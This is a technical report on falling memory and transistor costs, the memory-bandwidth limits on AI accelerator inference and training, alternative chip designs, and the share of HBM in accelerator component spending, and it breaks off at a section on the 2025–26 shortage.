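Halving the area of each element every three years would by itself lower prices by 21% a year. Until 1985, prices fell about twice as fast as that. Flamm attributes part of the difference to better circuit designs, such as smaller memory cells, and to extra layers of wiring. He links the slower decline between 1985 and 1995 to trade disputes that affected chip prices worldwide.

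The slowdown after 2011 has no such explanation. In the Bank of Korea's other index, which covers producer prices, DRAM fell 1% a year, nearly the same as in the table, and flash fell 6% a year, about half the rate in the table. Flamm warns that the Korean indexes are poorly documented, but in all the indexes prices fell at half the earlier rate or less.

Logic prices also began to fall more slowly. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels's index of the prices chip designers pay foundries (contract manufacturers) for finished wafers fell by 16% in 2005 and 8% in 2010, its last year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of microprocessor prices fell by almost 50% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015, when the bureau stopped publishing it. Flamm's own index of Intel's list prices for desktop processors follows the same pattern.

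One published study instead found that Intel's prices, adjusted for quality, had kept falling at the old rate. Flamm concludes that the study's statistical model probably left out features that affect price. Processor performance was also improving more slowly, which gave Intel less reason to discount older models. On a standard set of integer benchmarks, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 but by 17% a year after 2005.

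### Longer series for DRAM and flash

According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of a gigabyte of memory fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, or tenfold every five years. This average includes technologies older than DRAM, which Intel first sold in 1970. From 2010 onwards, the price fell by only 15% a year in John McCallum's dataset and 12% a year in one from the analysts Objective Analysis. AI Impacts doesn't know where Objective Analysis got its data, so the two datasets may not be independent.

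AI Impacts' fall of 12 to 15% a year differs from Flamm's flat prices after 2011 mostly because the two start at different dates. AI Impacts starts in 2010, when DRAM prices were still falling 38% a year. Seven quarters at that rate followed by five years of Flamm's 2% annual rise give an average fall of 10% a year. With inflation of about 2% a year, that is 12% in constant dollars, which matches the lower of AI Impacts' two rates.

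The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell another 46% per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. The price of HBM rose about 35% per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. A shortage then pushed memory prices back up to 2007 levels, TechSpot reported in August 2026.

Public records for flash are patchier because they switch products. Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024) covers 2003 to 2017 and mostly uses the cheapest USB flash devices its compiler could find. The compiler stopped because solid-state drives had become a better guide to the price of flash. Our World in Data's *Historical price of solid-state drives* (2024) covers those drives from 2013 to 2023. The Stanford dataset continues to 2026 but has only four rough estimates for the years before 2016.

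Company accounts avoid the change of product. Micron (2018) published yearly changes in its average selling prices, which chain together as follows:

| Fiscal year | DRAM price (2013 = 100) | NAND flash price (2013 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 100 | 100 |
| 2014 | 106 | 77 |
| 2015 | 94 | 64 |
| 2016 | 61 | 51 |
| 2017 | 73 | 47 |
| 2018 | 100 | 41 |

Flash became 59% cheaper in five years, or 16% a year, while the price of DRAM ended where it began. This fits the density record, in which flash kept improving quickly because manufacturers could stack its memory cells. In its filing for fiscal 2022, Micron reported that flash prices had generally fallen since 2017, by about 10% to nearly 50% a year.

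Stanford's retail series uses the cheapest listed price each month, which may belong to a discounted older product and can differ from what large buyers pay under contract. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) reproduces a chart that plots, for each year, the lowest price recorded up to then. This line can never rise, so it would hide any price increase during a shortage.

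### Intel's cost per transistor

Price includes the manufacturer's profit, so cost records are more useful for judging technology, but companies rarely publish them. In 2015 Intel showed its shareholders a chart of how the cost of its transistors had changed relative to the 130 nm node. Flamm read the numbers off that chart.

| Node | First product | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
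|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

From 2002 to 2012, processing cost per area rose by 5 to 8% a year, area per transistor fell by 21% a year, and cost per transistor fell by 14 to 18% a year. Each new node cut area per transistor by 38%, less than the ideal 50%, mainly because the wiring in processors was becoming more complex. Processing cost per area rose by only 9 to 18% per node, and would have had to rise by 61% to cancel the saving from smaller transistors.

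These numbers should be read with some caution. Flamm is puzzled that the area fell by exactly the same proportion at five successive nodes, and suspects that Intel plotted a long-run trend instead of averages from its factories. The costs probably exclude research and development.

Intel's figures also show that memory did not always lag behind logic. Between 2005 and 2011, DRAM prices fell by 38% a year, more than twice as fast as Intel's cost per transistor. Intel's cost then fell faster, by a reported 22% a year from 2012 to 2014, while DRAM prices were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016. Changing profits can move prices without any change in costs, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide over six years.

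### The same arithmetic for DRAM

If DRAM density doubles in ten years, as Patel and colleagues report, the area per bit falls by about 7% a year. Suppose that processing cost per area rises by 7% a year, the average for Intel from 2002 to 2012. The cost per bit then changes by a factor of

1.07 × 0.933 = 0.998

per year, so it stays flat. Higher processing costs use up the whole gain in density.

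The result depends heavily on both inputs. Teardowns suggest that density grew by 12 to 16% a year in the decade to 2024. No DRAM maker publishes its cost per wafer, and Intel's figure comes from a different kind of chip in an earlier decade. The table gives the yearly change in cost per bit for a range of assumptions. The last row uses the old pattern of halving the area every three years.

| Density growth per year | Processing cost per area flat | Processing cost up 3% a year | Processing cost up 7% a year |
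|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (doubling in ten years) | −7% | −4% | 0% |
| 12% | −11% | −8% | −4% |
| 16% | −14% | −11% | −8% |
| 26% (doubling in three years) | −21% | −18% | −15% |

If processing costs rose as fast as Intel's, the measured density growth would have cut the cost per bit by 4 to 8% a year, or 37 to 55% over the decade, so a flat cost per bit looks too pessimistic for that period. AI Impacts measured a faster decline in prices, of 10 to 13% a year before inflation. That would require processing costs to rise by at most about 3% a year, or profit margins to shrink. Either is possible, although Micron lists extra mask layers and fabrication steps among the things that could stop it from cutting its cost per bit.

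### Does the cost per logic transistor still fall?

Chip companies have disagreed since around 2012, when the 22 and 20 nm nodes arrived, about whether manufacturing costs are still falling as they used to. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay foundries to make them, complained that the decline in their costs had slowed or stopped. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. A Samsung marketing director said that transistors cost more at 14 nm and that the cost would keep rising, but Intel reported its fastest decline in transistor cost at 14 nm.

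Part of the disagreement comes from which costs each side counts. Flamm compared a 2015 chart from the foundry GlobalFoundries, which covered only the cost of processing wafers, with a widely copied chart that showed costs rising below 28 nm. The second chart probably included the cost of designing a chip and making the masks that print it. He cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if a company sells 100 million copies, and $270 if it sells one million. The same node can therefore make transistors cheaper for a phone company and more expensive for a smaller buyer.

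Patel and colleagues say that the cost per transistor is still falling at TSMC's newest nodes, 3 nm and 2 nm. They give no figures, and TSMC keeps its wafer prices confidential, but the gain in density determines how much wafer prices could rise without cancelling the saving. If logic cells became 35% denser, the middle of the range they give for two years of progress, a wafer could cost up to 35% more before the saving disappeared. A processor that is 30% SRAM would become only 22% denser overall, so its wafer could cost up to 22% more.

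Kurnal Insights estimates that 2 nm costs $0.42 per square millimetre, or roughly $30,000 for a 300 mm wafer from TSMC. On these assumptions, logic cells became cheaper per transistor only if a wafer on the previous node cost more than about $22,000, and the whole processor did only if it cost more than about $24,000. If the true figure lies between the two, transistors became cheaper in logic cells but not across the whole processor, so each side could be partly right. Either way, the saving is probably much smaller than the 14 to 18% a year that Intel reported for 2002 to 2012. Foundry customers also care about the price TSMC charges, which includes its profit.

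### Why memory prices depart from costs

The pass-through rate is the change in price for each dollar of change in cost. In a perfectly competitive industry with constant returns to scale, it is 1 when costs change for every producer, so prices fall by the full amount of any fall in manufacturing cost. With few sellers, it can be higher or lower. More than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, and the ten largest had 80% of the market. By 2024 the top three had more than 95%, according to Patel and colleagues. Each of the three is large enough to know that adding a factory will push down the price of everything else it sells.

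Booms and busts cause larger price swings. Because DRAM chips of the same type are nearly interchangeable, producers compete mostly on price. Factories already run close to capacity and new ones take years to build, so when demand rises, the price climbs until enough buyers give up. High profits then pay for expansion at several companies at once. When the new factories open, supply exceeds demand and the price collapses.

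Producers keep their factories running through much of the slump because most of their costs are fixed, so they lose less by selling below full cost than by stopping production. Micron acknowledges that its selling prices have at times been below its manufacturing costs. In the slump of fiscal 2023, its operating cash flow fell to $1.56 billion from $15.18 billion a year earlier. Micron (2023) attributed the expected recovery to "increasing demand and disciplined supply", meaning that producers were holding back output.

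Slower progress in density makes these swings worse. A factory that moves to a process with twice the density makes about twice as many bits from the same number of wafers. Density used to double every three years or so, which met much of the growth in demand. At 12% a year, doubling takes six years, so supply depends more on new factories. Falling costs also offset less of each price increase than they used to.

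### Reading a trend through the cycle

The simplest mistake is to measure from a price peak to a trough or the reverse. Micron's DRAM price fell by 15% a year from fiscal 2013 to 2016, then rose by 63% in two years. Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) shows DRAM prices falling by 12% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 64% a year from 1995 to 1998. Taken separately, these rates suggest that the technology stalled and then suddenly sped up. Over the full seven and a half years, prices fell by an average of 38% a year, close to Flamm's figure of 40% a year for 1975 to 1985.

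The same problem affects two statements by Patel and colleagues that are hard to reconcile. They write that DRAM prices fell tenfold over the last decade, or 21% a year. They also write that 16 Gb chips cost around $3 per gigabyte when they became widely available in 2016, peaked at nearly $5, and were back at about $3 by 2024. If both are right, nearly all of the tenfold fall must have happened between 2014 and 2016, but Micron's average DRAM price fell by only 42% between fiscal 2014 and 2016.

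Cost data also make the tenfold figure doubtful. Density grew three- to fourfold over that decade, so a tenfold fall in cost per bit would have required processing cost per area to drop 60 to 70%. Intel's costs rose, and so did the industry averages that Flamm cites for earlier decades.

Price cycles around a single trend can produce numbers as far apart as these. Suppose the trend price falls 12% a year, or by a factor of 3.6 over ten years. If the price starts the decade 60% above trend and ends it 40% below, the measured fall is almost tenfold. If it starts an eight-year period 40% below trend and ends 60% above, it finishes within 5% of where it started.

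The actual dates only partly fit this explanation. The 16 Gb chip did arrive during a slump, since Micron (2016) reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs) of just 18% for the last quarter of that fiscal year. But 2024 followed another slump and wasn't a boom on that scale. The $3 figure also tracks chips of one capacity, whereas the tenfold figure covers the whole market. A fall of 12 to 15% a year, or 3.6- to fivefold per decade, is a safer estimate than either statement, although AI Impacts' data stop before 2020.

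Comparing one slump with another gives a better estimate of technical progress than comparing arbitrary dates, because prices in a slump are closer to cost. Gross margins provide a second check, since manufacturing cost equals price × (1 − gross margin). With an 18% margin, each dollar of sales cost 82 cents to produce. If the company later sold memory at the same price with a 50% margin, its cost would have fallen by 39%. This method is less accurate for a company like Micron, whose overall margin combines DRAM and flash. Idle factories also raise the cost per bit in a slump, so part of the apparent improvement in the next boom comes from running the machines at full capacity.

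## What accelerator specifications and workload measurements show

Cheaper bits let designers add more memory, but they don't make a chip read its memory any faster. Whether a program waits for memory depends on the chip's specifications and the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte loaded.

### Compute and bandwidth per chip

Gholami and colleagues tracked server hardware for 20 years, starting from the type of machine used to train LeNet-5, an early neural network, in 1998. Peak compute, the number of operations per second a processor could perform if it never had to wait for data, rose 60,000-fold. DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold, and the bandwidth of the links between chips rose 30-fold. On average, compute tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and link bandwidth 1.4-fold.

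Part of the growth in compute came from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold gain to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, and a 16-bit number also takes half as long to load. Ma and Patterson exclude this effect by counting only 64-bit operations. By their count, Nvidia's GPUs gained 80-fold in compute and 17-fold in bandwidth between 2012 and 2022, or about 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold every two years. The gap between compute and bandwidth still widened, but more slowly than the 20-year figures suggest.

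The table gives 16-bit compute for recent Nvidia GPUs. The figures up to the B200 come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia and from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

| GPU | Compute (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
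| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| H200 (2024) | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

From the A100 to the B200, compute rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth fourfold. That entire gap opened between the A100 and the H100. The H200 has the same compute as the H100 but faster memory. With Rubin, bandwidth grew more than 16-bit compute, so Rubin has almost as much bandwidth per unit of compute as the A100 had.

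If programs switch to shorter numbers, however, compute has outgrown bandwidth, and the operations a chip can perform for each number it loads have increased by a factor of 2.5 in six years. The A100 could perform 312 operations per 16-bit number. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 could perform about 600 and Rubin can perform about 800. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly nine times its 16-bit rate, and at 22 TB/s it can load 44 trillion 4-bit numbers per second.

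Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni described a steeper trend at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. Fireside Alpha quotes him as saying that compute triples roughly every two years while HBM bandwidth doubles, which would widen the gap 3.4-fold in six years. Micron sells HBM and benefits when the need for it seems urgent, but accelerator specifications for short number formats also show compute growing faster than bandwidth.

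### The roofline model

The roofline model turns these specifications into a speed limit for a program:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak compute, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the program's arithmetic intensity. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises until intensity reaches P ÷ B and then stays flat, like a roof. The last column of the table above lists P ÷ B.

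Programs to the left of the corner are memory-bound, and programs to the right are compute-bound. On a B200, a program that performs 2 operations per byte can reach at most 8 × 2 = 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.7% of the peak. One that performs 1,000 operations per byte could reach the peak.

When a language model writes a reply, it loads each weight from memory for every token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per byte with 8-bit weights. When it reads a 1,000-token prompt, it can load each weight once and use it for all the tokens, which is about 2,000 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits how fast a model writes replies, while compute usually limits how fast it reads prompts.

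Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the difference on an Intel processor with two older models, BERT-Base and GPT-2. The two are similar in size and perform about the same number of operations, but BERT processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. GPT-2 took much longer because it had to load far more data.

### One user, then many

Consider a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each. It runs on a chip with 8 TB/s of bandwidth and 2.5 PFLOP/s of compute (2,500 trillion operations per second), roughly a B200. Each token requires reading 70 GB, so a single user gets at most

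8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 114 tokens per second

Each token also needs 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations. At 114 tokens per second, that is 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.6% of the chip's maximum.

The usual remedy is batching, which means serving many users in the same pass. Reading the weights takes 8.75 milliseconds regardless of batch size, while the arithmetic takes 0.056 milliseconds per user, so the two times are equal at 156 users. If nothing else used the memory, each of those users could receive 114 tokens per second, and the chip would be fully busy.

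But each user also needs a KV cache. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

With 16-bit numbers, the cache for Meta's Llama 3 70B takes about 0.33 MB per token of context, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128K tokens. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, which leaves 122 GB for caches after 70 GB of weights. The accelerator also has to read each user's whole cache for every new token. The table shows the resulting limits, ignoring all other delays.

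| Context per user | Users | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 1 | 71 GB | 112 | 112 |
| 4K | 32 | 113 GB | 71 | 2,270 |
| 4K | 90 | 191 GB | 42 | 3,770 |
| 32K | 11 | 188 GB | 43 | 470 |
| 128K | 2 | 156 GB | 51 | 103 |

With 90 users, the memory is full but the chip uses only a little over a fifth of its peak compute. More capacity would allow larger batches, but at a context of 4K tokens the program would stay memory-bound at any batch size, because reading each user's cache takes 0.17 milliseconds, about three times as long as that user's arithmetic. A large enough batch can make this model compute-bound only when contexts are shorter than about 1,400 tokens.

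An operator can also spread one model over many chips, each of which reads only its share of the weights. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of theoretical limits, estimates that systems with HBM3E level off at about 750 tokens per second per user for Llama 405B. A single chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would generate about 21, so reaching 750 takes the bandwidth of at least 36 chips. The world's supply of memory bandwidth has grown mostly because more chips have shipped. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, whereas doubling each chip's bandwidth every two years would account for only 1.4-fold a year.

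### Measurements of models writing replies

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports hardware counter readings from an H100 with 94 GB of memory running four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. When the chip read new prompts, its main matrix multiplications ran at 92% of peak throughput. When it wrote replies for one to eight users at a time, they ran at 7.9%, while the memory ran at about 64%. Waiting for data caused 70 to 84% of the delays in writing replies, compared with 19 to 36% in reading prompts.

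Even 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix instruction always processes 64 rows and each user fills only one. With one user, over 98% of the arithmetic is multiplication by zeros. For one operation in Llama 3 8B, a reading of 6.9% corresponded to useful work of 0.11% of the chip's peak. The limit under the roofline model is about 0.5%.

Larger batches raised throughput when they fit in memory. With 32 users and contexts of 2K tokens, matrix multiplications in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B ran at 73% of peak throughput, although half the rows were still empty. With contexts of 16K tokens, only four users fit, and throughput fell to 24% of peak. As in the table above, the model wrote replies efficiently only when contexts were short. Siavashi and colleagues estimate that most matrix multiplications would become compute-bound at 25 to 49 users per batch, but say operators rarely run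 batches that large because users would wait too long for each token.

A smaller, more direct experiment changes compute while keeping memory fixed. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports that programs generating replies can run about as fast with half the compute, as we would expect if memory limits their speed.

However, memory bandwidth is not the only thing that slows these programs. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time, and compared each result with the maximum speed the GPU's memory bandwidth would allow. An L4, a cheap card with 300 GB/s, reached 81% of its limit with a short context. An H100, with 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27% and was about four times as fast.

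Chen blames the time the host computer takes to launch each small program on the GPU. These launches take about as long on a fast GPU as on a slow one, so they take up a larger share of the fast GPU's shorter run. He tested this by recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it, which made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. The test partly supports his explanation, but the gain lifts the H100 only from 27% to about 34% of its limit, so most of the H100's shortfall must have other causes.

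*RPU* (2026) found that H100s sharing a model reached a similar 32% of peak bandwidth, which it also attributes to slow responses to memory requests and inefficient data exchange between parts of the chip between steps. The paper proposes a new chip for generating replies, which is a reason to stress the H100's faults, but Chen's independent measurements agree with its figure. The 114 tokens per second in the example is therefore an upper bound. Launch delays should matter less for a 70 GB model than for Chen's 15 GB models, because each small program runs longer.

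With much larger batches, the limit moves to attention, the part of the model that reads the KV cache. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four models small enough to serve hundreds of users on one H100. Going from one user to 256 raised the output of Meta's OPT-2.7B only 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. Attention performed 0.5 to 1 operation per byte at any batch size, and at the largest batches it used 93 to 96% of the card's maximum memory bandwidth.

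Siavashi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about attention. With 32 users, attention took half the time in one of their models, but most of that was spent waiting for threads to synchronise, so faster memory would not have helped. The studies used different attention programs and very different batch sizes. OPT also keeps a separate cache for each attention head, while the newer models share caches between heads and read fewer bytes. Batches of 32 probably don't saturate memory in such models, though batches of hundreds might.

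Recasens and colleagues also found that, although memory was the main limit, the host computer took up to 30% of the time when running the smallest model. Running several copies of that model on one GPU, so that one copy could work while another waited for the host, raised total output by 34%.

An accelerator also wastes energy while it waits for data from memory. *RPU* reports that an H100 drew 90% of its power limit while reading prompts and 34% while writing replies, when it did far less arithmetic. Each useful operation took about 1 picojoule in compute-bound work and 10 to 1,000 times as much when the chip wrote replies in small batches, because moving data uses far more energy than multiplying it.

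### Training

Training resembles reading a prompt, because the accelerator processes long texts in parallel and uses each weight many times per load. Its arithmetic therefore depends less on bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90% of peak compute on an H100, while FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention program, reaches about 35%. FlashAttention-2 reached 50 to 73% on the A100, which has more bandwidth relative to its compute. These measurements cover single operations, so they are weaker evidence than the inference studies, which timed whole models.

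Memory isn't always the cause of low measured performance. In an independent benchmark that the same review cites, AMD's MI300X performed 620 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with the 1,307 trillion that AMD advertised. The review attributes the gap to AMD's less mature software. The MI300X was slower than an H100 despite having more memory bandwidth.

Memory constrains training mostly through capacity and through the links between chips. A chip has to store intermediate results and the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, so Gholami and colleagues assume that the largest model it can train takes up about a sixth of its memory. They found that every two years between 2018 and 2022, large language models grew 410-fold while memory per GPU doubled. Developers therefore had to split models across many chips, which exchange data over links. The bandwidth of these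 links has grown even more slowly than DRAM bandwidth.

Software has reduced some of the need for memory. Microsoft's ZeRO framework removes duplicate copies of the optimiser's data and can train models eight times as large in the same memory. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them also saves memory. With these methods, slow memory progress may hold back hardware less in the long run.

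### Fewer bytes for each token

The simplest way to reduce memory traffic is to store weights in fewer bits. Cutting the 70-billion-weight model from 8 to 4 bits would halve the data per token and double the limit to 228 tokens per second. Gholami and colleagues report that 4-bit weights usually reduce accuracy only slightly, but going lower is much harder. The intermediate results passed between layers are harder to store in fewer bits than weights are, because a few of them are around a hundred times larger than the rest.

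A model with smaller weights does not always run faster. Chen tested three 4-bit versions of one model on an L4. Their weights were a quarter of the original size, which should have made them almost four times as fast.

| Version of the model | Time per token | Speed relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 62.3 ms | 1.0 |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 1.05 |
| 4-bit, AWQ with Marlin | 45.2 ms | 1.4 |
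| 4-bit, GPTQ with ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.6 |

The weights were about the same size in all three 4-bit versions, which differed only in the software that multiplied them. Chip designers have also responded to shorter number formats by adding more compute for them, as in Rubin. Programs then load fewer bytes, but the multipliers also finish sooner, so much of the extra compute still has to wait for data.

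Mixture-of-experts models save bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token, so a single user could get tokens 3.6 times as fast as from a dense model of the same size. The hardware still has to store all the weights, which is why Ma and Patterson say such models make inference harder even though they help training. DeepSeek's R1 has 670 GB of weights, according to *BOOST* (2026), so storing them takes at least four B200s.

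The bandwidth saving also shrinks in large batches, because different users need different experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts per token. If the picks were random, 16 users would together need about 64% of the experts, and 32 users about 87%. Siavashi and colleagues measured 5.3 milliseconds per token for this model with one user, compared with 22.9 for the dense Qwen3-32B. With 32 users, both models took about 1 millisecond per token. The two models had different context lengths in these tests, so the comparison is rough, but the large advantage Qwen3-30B-A3B had with one user was gone.

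Model designers can also shrink the KV cache. In the original design, each attention head has its own cached keys and values. Sharing one set among all heads divides the cache's size by the number of heads but reduces quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, which shares each set among several heads, loses little quality and is now common. It makes the cache of Llama 3 8B about a quarter the size of Llama 2 7B's.

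DeepSeek went further by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. BOOST reports that R1 needs a cache of about 1 GB per user at 32K tokens, a tenth of the 10.7 GB that Llama 3 70B needs, though R1 is a much larger model. If the model in the example had a cache that small, about 110 users could hold 32K-token conversations on one chip instead of 11, at about the same speed for each. The design makes the model more complicated, and the developer has to choose it before training, so it can't be applied to an existing model.

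Speculative decoding uses multipliers that would otherwise be idle. A small model predicts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. The output is the same as if the large model had generated the text alone. Wrong predictions waste arithmetic, but this matters little when most of the multipliers would have been idle. The gain shrinks in large batches, which leave fewer multipliers idle.

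Another option is to process prompts and generate replies on separate groups of chips, so that each group can use hardware suited to its task. This is now common, but it can waste memory. According to *RAPID-Serve*, if both groups have the same number of similar GPUs, up to half the total memory capacity can go unused, because most of the time the caches are on the chips that generate replies.

### Slower memory with more capacity

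Some designers accept less bandwidth in return for more capacity, so that more users fit in each batch. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) simulated such a chip and found that larger batches more than made up for its slower memory. Throughput rose 1.42-fold and performance per unit of cost 3.41-fold.

Qualcomm is taking the same approach with its AI200, which has 768 GB of LPDDR, the memory used in phones. This approach suits work where nobody is waiting for an answer, such as processing documents overnight, better than live conversation, where each user still waits for the chip to read all the weights. It also does little for long contexts, because the chip has to read each cache as well as store it.

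### Chips with SRAM instead of HBM

Groq and Cerebras instead accept less memory per chip in exchange for more bandwidth. A Groq chip has about 230 MB of SRAM that delivers around 80 TB/s, ten times the bandwidth of a B200. Serving a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about 576 of these chips in nine racks, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Together they generate about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100, and use 1 to 3 joules per token.

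At that speed, each token takes 3.3 milliseconds. Reading 70 GB at 80 TB/s would take 0.9 milliseconds even if the chips worked one after another, so most of the time now goes to something else, such as arithmetic or communication between chips. SRAM can remove the wait for memory, but it is very expensive.

Cerebras builds a single chip out of a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 has 46,225 mm² of silicon, about 57 times the area of an H100, and 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM. The 70 GB model would need two WSE-3s, even without a KV cache. SRAM cells hardly shrink any more, so later manufacturing nodes will not make storing models in SRAM much cheaper.

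Some customers accept the cost to get faster replies. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 MW of Cerebras capacity through 2028 for more than $10 billion, mainly for models that write long chains of reasoning, where slow replies are most annoying. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), such chips are appealing because, when a program is waiting for memory, a watt used for bandwidth produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

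SambaNova's SN40L is a less extreme design that combines SRAM with HBM and ordinary DRAM. It has less bandwidth than a pure-SRAM design, but it doesn't need hundreds of chips to hold a model. It reportedly serves a 70-billion-weight model on 16 chips.

### Processing in and near memory

Processing in memory puts small processors on the DRAM chip, next to the memory cells. Data travels a very short distance, and Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. But logic made with a DRAM manufacturing process is slow and uses a lot of power, and every processor takes area away from memory cells. Such chips would also sell in smaller volumes, so each gigabyte would cost more.

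Software is the bigger obstacle to processing in memory. Each processor can access only its own block of 32 to 64 MB, so a 70 GB model would have to be split into 1,100 to 2,200 pieces that rarely need data from each other. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, say that in their experience this is too hard for large language models in data centres. They prefer processing near memory, which puts the logic on a separate chip beside or underneath the DRAM. This offers 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, and each piece can be 16 to 32 GB, so the same model would need only three to five. The logic chip can be made with a process designed for logic, but stacking it with memory makes both harder to cool.

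*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* is more optimistic and calls processing in memory, used alongside GPUs, the most promising near-term response to the memory wall. The disagreement is partly over terms, since the review groups computing in memory with computing near memory. Ma and Patterson themselves think processing in memory may work on phones, where models are smaller, only one user is waiting and saving energy matters more. In data centres, no design of either kind has yet shown large enough savings on a major commercial service to justify rewriting the software.

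## What component spending and the 2025–26 memory shortage show

Programs may spend most of their time waiting for memory even in a year when companies can build as many accelerators as they want. The number they can build depends on the supply of parts, and the evidence on that supply comes from estimates of what chip designers spend on each part and from the DRAM shortage that began in 2025.

### What the parts of an accelerator cost

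Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the parts of their AI chips in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. For each chip, it estimated the cost of the HBM, logic chips, packaging and other parts, such as power delivery, and multiplied these costs by the number of chips produced. The companies don't publish these costs, so Epoch AI estimated them from financial disclosures, suppliers' filings and analysts' reports.

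| Component | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 | Fall in total if the late-2025 cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) | 31.5% |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) | 6.5% |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) | 7.5% |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) | 5% |

The ranges in brackets come from varying one component's cost from its 5th to its 95th percentile while holding the other costs at their medians. Epoch AI also calculated wider ranges by setting one component at one extreme and all the others at the opposite extreme. This puts memory's share at 42–62% in early 2024 and 54–73% in late 2025. These ranges overlap, so the share might not have risen, but that would take large errors in opposite directions at the two dates. Since Epoch AI used the same method for both, the rise is probably real.

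Total spending on parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Logic's share held steady, so spending on it also more than doubled. Spending on memory grew faster largely because new chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 141 GB on the H200, according to Epoch AI.

The last column of the table shows how much a cheaper component would save. If nothing else changed, halving the cost of logic would cut the cost of an average accelerator's parts by 6.5%, while halving the cost of memory would cut it by about 31%. Even on the wide ranges, halving the cost of memory saves more, at 27 to 36% compared with 4.5 to 9.5% for logic.

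Epoch AI's figures are the prices chip designers pay, which include the memory makers' profit, so competition alone could halve the price of HBM. The figures leave out networking, the rest of the server and the designer's own profit, so a company buying a complete system would save well under 31%. Designers would probably respond to cheaper memory by using more of it, which would make each chip more useful instead of cheaper.

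A component's share of spending also doesn't show whether it limits production, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, even though it accounted for less than a fifth of spending and memory for more than half.

### The shortage

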